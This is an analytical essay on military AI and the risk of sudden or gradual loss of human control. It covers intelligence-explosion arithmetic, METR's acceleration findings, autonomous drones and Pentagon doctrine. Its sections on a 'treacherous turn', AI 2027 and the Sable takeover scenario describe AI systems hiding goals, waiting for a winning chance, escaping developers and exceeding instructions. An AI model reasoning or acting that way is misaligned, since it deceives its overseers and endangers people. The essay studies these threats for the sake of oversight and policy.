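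In the best-known case, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported an American missile launch just after midnight on 26 September 1983, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and feared retaliation. The system eventually reported five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he distrusted the new system and thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust.

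Petrov had even more reason for doubt than he could have known that night, because a real attack is so rare that most alarms from even a good system will be false. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once every ten years, and that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. In 1,000 years, it would give 100 false alarms and one true one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is:

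1 ÷ 101 ≈ 1 per cent

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would still be ten for each real alarm, but officers would see a false alarm only about once a century. They would have almost no practice in doubting the system, and its excellent record would strengthen their automation bias.

### AI in nuclear command networks

Most nuclear states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but AI can still shape what those humans believe. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for linking all its forces in a network includes connecting nuclear command and communications. AI is central to how that network interprets incoming data.

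AI could make false alarms less dangerous. It could compare a warning with weather, satellite images and earlier faults within seconds, leaving leaders more of the few minutes they may have to decide. A system trained to recognize sunlight in satellite data might have dismissed the 1983 alarm before it reached Petrov. But nobody has data from a modern warning system during a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the software on simulations that might not resemble one.

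The way AI combines information may matter more than its speed. American warning officers look for confirmation from both heat-detecting satellites and ground radars, because one fault is unlikely to affect both. If a model merges the two into a single estimate, officers may no longer be able to tell whether the sensors agreed or the model inferred one reading from the other. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 incident, two batteries confirmed each other's mistake, but they used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Commanders could keep the original readings on a separate display and require an officer who has not seen the model's conclusion to check them, though this would use up some of the time the AI had saved.

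## The case for and against a sudden loss of control

The Patriot crews deferred to software that was far less capable than they were. In the most alarming predictions about AI, a system instead becomes much better than its operators at planning, hacking and persuasion, and they lose control of it within months or even hours.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

"Sudden" can describe a jump in AI ability. A developer's AI might go from helping its researchers to far surpassing them in about a year, leaving armed forces little time to adapt.

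A sudden loss of control can also mean a change in the AI system's behaviour. A system that has a goal its operators would forbid has a reason to cooperate for as long as it would lose a confrontation. Once it expects to win, that reason disappears. Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in 2014.

Gradual improvement can also seem sudden when it crosses a threshold. Suppose the drone unit's planning agent gets slightly better every month at predicting which proposals officers will approve. Eventually it can reliably get a bad proposal past them, even though it has barely changed since the month before.

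A sudden loss of control requires fast progress only if it comes from a jump in ability. A planning agent that had improved slowly for ten years could still surprise the staff at its headquarters by turning on them, if it had been waiting for an opportunity. Evidence that AI research is speeding up therefore suggests that a jump is more likely, but it is a poor guide to whether an AI system is waiting for such an opportunity.

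### How an intelligence explosion would work

The main argument for a sudden jump in AI capabilities is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress accelerates as a result. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. A modern version assumes that the number of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency doubles the speed of research. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each doubling also takes more work than the last.

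The outcome depends on a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. One doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. That research also goes twice as fast, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

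If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows. The table shows how much r matters if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times as efficient) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 510 years |
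| 0.83 | 1.15 | about 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 20 months |

Nobody has measured r directly for research done entirely by AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, and Tom Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. That range allows for either a rapid explosion or none at all.

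Even with a high r, the acceleration would end when researchers ran out of improvements to find. In an example from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI could arrive, human researchers would have taken five to ten years to reach that point, and AI that worked 100 times as fast would take 18 to 37 days.

### Whether chips would hold research back

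The simple model assumes that research speeds up as much as researchers do, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard economic formula in which labour and chips for experiments matter equally. With ten times the labour and the same chips, research speeds up by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Under that formula, an explosion would need r above 2 instead of above 1, unless the estimate of r already accounts for the fixed supply of chips.

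A strict bottleneck would limit the speedup further. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where faster coding cannot substitute at all for researchers' other work. If that work takes up half their time, even instant coding could at most double their output.

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to test whether labour could replace chips in AI research. They found that it largely could in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which took into account that frontier research needs ever larger experiments. The data were too sparse to show which version was right.

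*AI 2027* includes a severe bottleneck. In March 2027 its fictional company, OpenBrain, has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast. The disagreement is therefore about how severe the bottleneck is.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3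 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, estimates that doubling the overall pace takes about ten times as much research labour. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Because experiments also need chips, research labour has to grow by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

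METR's figure warrants caution. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmark scores, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redacted material. Outsiders therefore cannot check the finding that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

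AI also could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. A full intelligence explosion has therefore not started. METR measured an earlier stage, in which AI makes human researchers much faster.

### Unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how fast a particular weakness can disappear. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes simple games played on a grid of coloured squares. Players receive no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal. The score depends on how many moves they need compared with people, so trying everything earns little credit. People could solve all of the games, but frontier models scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

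By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent, according to two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz that month. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

Some of this gain may come from practice on similar games. The foundation believes developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. One version of Gemini 3 used those puzzles' colour code, although its prompt hadn't mentioned it. For the new benchmark, the foundation tried to make the hidden games different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful.

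An intruder inside a missile or a military network also has to learn an unfamiliar system without a manual, and this has so far been one of the main obstacles to hacking weapons. The games are much more forgiving, since they wait for each move and the player can start again. Still, anyone who relied in March on AI's weakness at this kind of learning to keep it away from unfamiliar weapons would have had to reconsider by November.

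### When a jump depends on the metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. If dangerous abilities emerged in this way, tests of current models would give little warning of what later models could do. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most of the jumps resulted from the choice of metric. On one large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two metrics, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer.

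A cyberattack of 20 steps, in which every step has to work, shows the effect.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that the whole attack works |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent |

Performance on individual steps improves steadily, while the number of successful attacks stays near zero and then jumps. Schaeffer's argument implies that forecasters can predict the jump by measuring the steps. A headquarters would still see the harm rise suddenly, because an attack that fails at step 19 does none and one that succeeds does a great deal. The dispute is not completely settled, because in 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance level until a model's general skill at predicting text passed a certain point, even with metrics that gave partial credit.

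### What steady trends imply

Task length is the best-known measure of steady AI progress. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers time people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to a model and find the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. That length was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

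Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Suppose an expert would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to prepare an attack on an army's command network. At one doubling every four months from 12 hours, AI would have an even chance of completing the job after:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 12) × 4 ≈ 30 months

That would be around August 2028. The attack would seem sudden to the army, even though the trend behind it would have been visible for years.

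The date is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the 95 per cent range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will speed up. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

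Progress is also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but are weaker on those that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Developers can train models more easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing a working exploit, than on tasks like planning a campaign, where nobody can quickly check whether the plan was sound. If this difference persists, AI will become dangerous at hacking well before it can plan a takeover.

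### An AI system that waits

A treacherous turn can follow from simple reasoning about risk. Suppose an AI system assigns 100 points to a successful takeover, 60 to continued service and zero to being discovered. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If that chance rises from 59 to 61 per cent in a month, the system will switch from serving its operators to attempting a takeover, even though its ability has hardly changed. Its good behaviour up to that point is little evidence of what it will do next, especially since current models often suspect when they are being tested.

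In the *AI 2027* scenario, the developer OpenBrain has a model that tells fewer lies by April 2027, but its safety team cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

However, waiting is also risky for the AI system. Developers replace models within months, and a successor may have different goals. A model that expects to be replaced therefore has reason to act early, when it will probably fail and its developer will probably notice. It could try to pass its goals on to its successor, as OpenBrain's AI does, but that takes more skill and creates another chance of discovery. A model that waits also has to keep its plan hidden in every copy of itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted at once and wrote in plain English that they were exceeding their instructions.

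That may change if developers let models reason in a form that people cannot read. The scenario predicted that this would happen by about April 2027, and it acknowledges that its story would be much more hopeful if AI systems still reasoned mostly in honest English when they began to automate research. No experiment has shown a model waiting for months for a chance to take over, so the case for a treacherous turn rests on argument, although a successful turn would leave no evidence until it was too late.

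### How the AI gets its weapons

In "Race", one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the AI receives its weapons legally. The United States deploys it throughout the armed forces and government because it performs extremely well on tests and China is close behind. The AI encourages the deployment by pointing to the race with China. It then directs a rapid build-up of factories and robots, which people approve because they believe it is on their side. When it has enough robots to do without people, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors.

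In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a fictional AI, Sable, that gains power without an army. Sable secretly escapes from its developer, obtains money and gets people to work for it. It arranges the release of a virus that causes cancer, and the survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one of many possible paths. Their central claim is that a superintelligence would win by some route, just as one can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves.

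In chess, though, both sides start with equal forces and can see the whole board. A superintelligence would start with no forces of its own and would have to learn about the world partly through slow experiments. The analogy supports the claim that a superintelligence would make better decisions than people, but not the claim that better decisions would always be enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people can't list the options open to a much more intelligent opponent. That is true, but it makes their claim hard to test before such an AI exists.

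In one story, the operators willingly hand over control, and in the other, the AI avoids military systems because it has easier ways to win. Neither begins with an AI breaking into weapons and turning them on their owners, so if these stories are right, securing weapons against hackers would do little to prevent the catastrophe they describe. Until the AI attacks, the willing handover also resembles gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as people leave more and more decisions to AI.

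### Checking the scenario against events

*AI 2027* gives dates for many of its predictions, so readers can check them.

| Prediction | Date in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best model scores 85 per cent on a standard coding test | Mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead | Late 2025 | Lead of 0 to 2 months among top American companies |
| AI is bad at unfamiliar video games | Early 2026 | Below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March, but up to 79 per cent by November |
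| Pentagon expands its AI contracts, but integration is slow | Late 2026 | GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, and Maven ran a language model during the war with Iran |
| AI is only slightly worse than the best human hackers | February 2027 | Two models took over a hardened test network in 2026 |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had reached about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in its own scenario. In late 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used METR's assessment to calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Military adoption of AI and AI hacking have also come earlier than the scenario predicted.

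The group behind the scenario now expects an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, and gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts deserve attention but not much confidence, because the group's expected dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In August 2026, under even its most aggressive model, the chance of the acceleration that the group inferred three months later was less than 4 per cent. Forecasters at FutureSearch had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention, but wrote after a year that many of the scenario's predictions had been close to what happened.

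The predictions that have come true are mostly about software. The ones that would matter most to an army, such as AI deceiving its developers about its goals for months or directing a build-up of robots, are set in 2027 or later. A scenario that correctly predicts how fast AI improves may still be wrong about what the AI will do.

### Slow armies, rival AIs and early warnings

A common reply is that armed forces adopt new technology too slowly for a sudden jump in AI capability in a laboratory to matter. One scenario from CFG, a European think tank, assumes that AI needs a lot of customisation, security review and staff training before it is useful. That scenario concerns business, but armies need all three as well, and often more of each. The argument is strong for weapons, which take years to buy, and weaker for software at headquarters. GenAI.mil gave staff access to new models without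 requiring new vehicles or radios. A government that feared losing a war might also skip its own procedures, as the one in *AI 2027* does.

Physical production is slower still. An AI that wanted its own army would need factories, materials, fuel and repairs, and these don't double every few months just because software does. Even in the "Race" ending, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 but the attack on humanity comes only in mid-2030, after the near term is over. A fast jump in software could still end in a loss of control, but the "Race" ending allows more than two years for the physical part of this route.

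Rival AI systems could also check one another. A model that tried to take over would face models from other companies and countries, and the leading developers are close in capability. But if AI research accelerates, a small lead becomes more valuable. A company two months ahead whose research runs at ten times the normal speed is 20 months ahead at the normal pace. Rival AIs might also prefer a deal to a fight. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal, though the American AI is loyal to people in only one of them.

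Perhaps the most hopeful reply is that there would be early warnings, since a jump would probably follow months of visible acceleration. Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario, expects hacking to be one such warning. He argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, that governments will have to confront AI security when models master hacking, which gives them time to make rules before models master biological weapons.

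Developers and experts have a mixed record of noticing such warnings. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Independent experts missed the change too. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

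People may also notice a warning and not act on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development while his company was speeding up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A developer that stops alone may lose its lead, and an army that delays a new model may fear that its enemy won't do the same.

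### Whether a jump could outrun weapons testing

If one developer's AI suddenly became much more capable, the danger would come from what the new AI could do to drones from outside, and from any military systems connected to it. Drones already in service would keep the same software, so their recognition models would be no more capable than before.

Testing can fall behind most easily on hacking. Testers check a weapon against the attackers they can imitate at the time, and militaries may rely on the result for years. The best score on ExploitGym more than doubled in four months, while a software fix can take much longer to reach every unit of a weapon. A launcher that was adequately protected when it passed its test could become vulnerable without any change to the launcher itself. This has probably already begun for weapons with old commercial components, and it doesn't require an intelligence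 explosion.

The planning agent at headquarters raises a different problem, because the army may replace its underlying model. Suppose a full test takes a year and the supplier releases a new model every three months. By the time testers approve a model, the supplier has released four newer ones. If progress has doubled in speed, that year brings as much improvement as two years did before. Staff who install the latest model are using an agent that nobody has fully tested, and its good record comes from an earlier model that may have behaved differently.

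An army could avoid this by keeping the approved version until testers have checked the next one. But its planning agent would then be weaker than that of an enemy who took the risk, and in wartime its commanders would be under pressure to do the same. A safer approach is to limit how quickly the agent gains control over weapons. If a new model can propose targets but an older, simpler system controls whether a drone can launch, a sudden improvement in the model does not automatically give it more power. The officers who approve its proposals would still have to judge the work of an AI much more capable than the one they trained with.

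## The case for and against a gradual loss of control

In a gradual loss of control, each step looks reasonable to the person who takes it, and nobody decides to put software in charge. For example, an army that lets only an older, simpler system launch its drones will keep that limit for as long as its officers think it is worth the delay. They might lift it for one unit under heavy jamming, then for neighbouring units, and eventually for every unit because the exceptions had worked.

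### A drone without an antenna

Jamming is often the first reason militaries hand over a decision to software, as it was when both armies in Ukraine adopted terminal guidance, which still leaves the choice of target to a pilot. Russia appears to have gone further on 6 July 2026, when its small winged Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times investigated the attack, relying on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises that investigation.

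The drones had cameras but no antennas, so an operator could not reach them, and the group of about six sent no radio signals. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell these in Russia, but buyers can find them on resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). One drone's memory was unencrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images it used to stay on course. They said its code also showed which kinds of objects it was trained to attack. They believe that an operator chose the petrol station and the software chose the final target there, such as a propane tank.

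The hardware is the best-established part of this account. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. The interpretation of the code comes from one side in the war. The deaths are also not evidence that the software selected people as targets. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and its debris killed the three civilians.

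The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that this drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that a person chose the petrol station and the type of target, and decided to launch. Israel's Harpy, a much older weapon, circles until an enemy radar switches on and then dives at it. The Pentagon's definitions are compatible with his view, because they class a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. The tanks at one petrol station might be such a group.

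The missing antenna mattered more to the Russian operators than the label, because it meant nobody could have recalled the drones if Russian troops had reached the petrol station after launch. The operators had given up control on purpose, though only for one short flight. Ukraine is running similar experiments. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

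### Speed, numbers and rivals

At headquarters, the pressure to delegate comes mostly from speed. During the war with Iran, American forces using Maven struck about one target every three minutes. Suppose a careful check of one target takes half an hour. Checking 2,000 targets then takes 1,000 hours of officers' time, and over 96 hours that requires:

1,000 ÷ 96 ≈ 10 officers on duty at all times

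A large headquarters can spare ten officers to review targets. If targets came ten times as fast, it would need about a hundred officers to keep spending thirty minutes on each, or the same ten could spend three minutes on each. Careful human review would therefore require more officers but would still be possible, and an army that stopped doing it would be choosing not to assign enough of them.

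The Pentagon may be preparing for that choice. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), in which the Russian state agency Sputnik relays a Western press report, describes a revised American targeting doctrine. Humans initiate actions under current rules, but the doctrine discusses a possible move to AI initiating them under human control. It cites the speed of future wars and rivals' success with AI as reasons the military might need full autonomy.

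Large numbers of drones create a similar problem. If every drone needs its own pilot, a unit of twelve soldiers with sixty drones can fly only twelve at once. To fly all sixty together, each soldier must supervise five, so the drones have to operate mostly on their own. The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to field drones in large numbers, and a memo of 30 November 2026 gives it the task of building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). But a shortage of people to supervise the drones is so far a prediction, and the same memo sets a deadline for guidance to the services on careers in robotics, so the Pentagon also expects to need more specialists.

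Rivalry makes each step harder to refuse. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some American defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In a hypothetical battle, two equal armies each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one stops requiring human approval, it reacts faster and its chance rises to 60 per cent. The other then does the same, and both are back at 50 per cent with less control than before.

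This logic depends on autonomy being an advantage. If unsupervised weapons hit friendly troops often enough, an army that stops requiring human approval lowers its chance of winning, and its rival has no reason to follow. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, American commanders added a human check, even though the war was still going on.

### Approval in twenty seconds

An army can have a person approve every decision and still lose most of the benefit of human review. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* described Lavender, Israel's system for listing people as targets, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and officers often checked little more than whether the person was a man. The magazine also reported that the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military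 replied that Lavender was only a database for comparing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If officers had reviewed all 37,000 people on the list, the difference in effort would have been:

- at 20 seconds each: about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one officer
- at 30 minutes each: 18,500 hours, or more than nine years' work

An army can shorten its checks from the second figure to the first without changing any rule. Automation bias makes the shorter check feel safe, because most of the machine's proposals are good. In both cases, the army could truthfully tell an outside observer that a human approved every strike.

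A better measure is how many wrong proposals the officers reject. If a system is wrong in 10 of every 100 proposals and officers reject only one, at least nine wrong ones get through. Commanders rarely know the error rate in war, but they could occasionally insert a proposal they know is wrong and see whether officers reject it.

### Why governments need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people influence governments and economies deliberately, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, and also in a way that is easier to overlook. These institutions cannot work without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

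Armed forces are one of the main examples in the case for a gradual loss of control. A government that mistreats its soldiers, or does too much harm to the population they come from, risks being overthrown or finding that nobody will defend it. Replacing soldiers, police and intelligence analysts with machines would weaken this restraint and soldiers' power to refuse orders. Better surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they grew, which would remove revolt as a last resort.

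The result resembles the AI-enabled coups described earlier, but nobody has to plot it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because their rivals do, and because software is cheaper than officials and doesn't build its own power base. Citizens' influence could decline even if every system followed its instructions correctly, so the paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. It also states that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

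The historical evidence is mixed. The paper cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their populations because they needed taxes and soldiers. It also points to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore taxpayers because they depend on them less. But Norway has remained a democracy despite its enormous oil income, probably because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. Many European countries also ended conscription after the Cold War without taking away anyone's vote. However, they still needed people as workers and taxpayers, so their experience shows only that a state can remain democratic when it stops needing people in one of these roles, and nobody has seen a state stop needing them in all of them.

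In this argument, the weapons may keep obeying the people with lawful authority over them, so nobody has subverted them. Citizens lose control first. The operators lose it when ministers and generals rely on AI to interpret events, draft options and check results, and can no longer tell whether the orders they sign are good. Armies will still need large numbers of people in 2029, so in the near term the process could start but is very unlikely to finish.

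### Slow damage and sudden collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks to humanity's survival. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that responsibility for risks of this broad type spreads across many people and organisations, so ordinary ways of holding someone accountable work badly.

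An army might train fewer pilots because its drones fly themselves, and its staff might read only the planning agent's summaries instead of the original reports. A neighboring rival makes similar changes, and the officers who used to telephone each other retire without successors. None of this is a disaster, but when a drone strays over the border, neither side has people who can quickly find out what happened and persuade the other that it was an accident.

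The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an earlier version of the idea in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He argued that machine learning is much better at pursuing what people can measure than what they want. A police force might use it to reduce reported crimes instead of actual crimes. An army could use it to increase its count of targets destroyed, and its reports would improve while its position in the war got worse.

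The essay's second half describes a more violent outcome, in which some AI systems might learn to seek influence and behave well for as long as that served them. Christiano expected the point of no return to come during a period of vulnerability, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, when one failure could set off others. The scenario behind much of the later work on gradual loss of control therefore also includes a sudden failure at the end.

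*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios, notes that gradual accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is a weak point because if AI visibly damaged institutions for ten years, people would have that long to restrict it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a society's usual defences would be weakening at the same time. For example, voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation would have more money to influence it. How strong that effect would be is unknown, and their paper gives no estimate.

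### Commanders want weapons that obey

Officers have strong reasons to resist losing control, because their careers and often their lives depend on weapons that do what they expect. Soldiers will refuse to stand near a launcher that fails one time in fifty, though a company might accept that failure rate in a customer-service program. Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has insisted on confidence in human control before AI is used in lethal operations, according to the trade site Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which cites AP.

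This objection is convincing for unreliable weapons but less so for reliable ones. A commander who values obedience may be keen to automate, because a machine that never questions an order seems more obedient than a soldier. The danger is that the machine will also carry out orders based on a false report or a misread map, which a soldier on the spot might have questioned.

Militaries can also take back authority they have delegated. During the Iraq war, the US Air Force ended Patriot units' freedom to fire with a single order. Much of today's delegation is a software setting, which a commander can change even faster. But returning to human control requires equipment and staff that may no longer be there. Nobody can restore human control to a drone built without an antenna, and a unit cut from a dozen soldiers to three cannot immediately go back to flying each drone by hand.

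Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process in the economy, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. People stop learning a skill because they expect machines to take it over, and the shortage of skilled people then makes the machines necessary. An army could avoid this by making its units train regularly without automation, as some navies still teach officers to navigate by the stars. This training would need only modest staff and time in peacetime, but in a long war commanders would be tempted to divert both to the fighting.

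AI could also improve human oversight. A second model could check every proposed strike against lists of hospitals and friendly positions, reviewing the thousandth as thoroughly as the first. It could pick out the twenty proposals in a thousand that most need an officer's review. This is probably the best answer to the problem of speed, because officers could use their limited time on those proposals. But both models may share training data or rely on the same reports, and so make the same mistake. Officers who trust the second model would then never look at the proposals it wrongly passed.

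### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is about to take control away from people, suddenly or gradually. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. In their view, a new AI ability matters only after companies have turned it into products and organisations have changed how they work. Organisations do this slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes.

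They also think the market discourages reckless use, because a business that lets poorly controlled AI run its operations will lose money, face lawsuits and attract regulators. On this view, people keep building controls as the technology spreads, and the better policy is to make society resilient to failures instead of trying to predict the worst one.

Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that AI was spreading much faster than earlier technologies, partly because individuals can use it without waiting for their employers. Military experience partly supports both sides. Headquarters have adopted AI models quickly, but having access to a model is different from reorganising an army around it.

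The more serious difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because of its secrecy and unusual dynamics. The restraints they rely on are weaker in war. Nobody on the battlefield can sue, regulators have little access, and much of the harm from a mistake falls on civilians or the enemy. A weapon that hits its own side is an exception, since the army using it suffers the harm immediately.

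Slow adoption is also compatible with a gradual loss of control, since an army could hand over its decisions over twenty years. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect enough time to notice and respond, but whether anyone uses that time depends largely on the rules that governments set.

### An American directive under revision

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define how much is appropriate. When the Pentagon last updated the directive, in January 2023, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of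 urgent military need.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites it to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive includes a process for approving fully autonomous weapons. It requires a person to decide how and where to use such a weapon, but not to approve each shot.

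The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a military cyber agent or, on a natural reading, a planning agent that proposes targets. These two kinds of system most resemble the AI agents that have exceeded their instructions in tests. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

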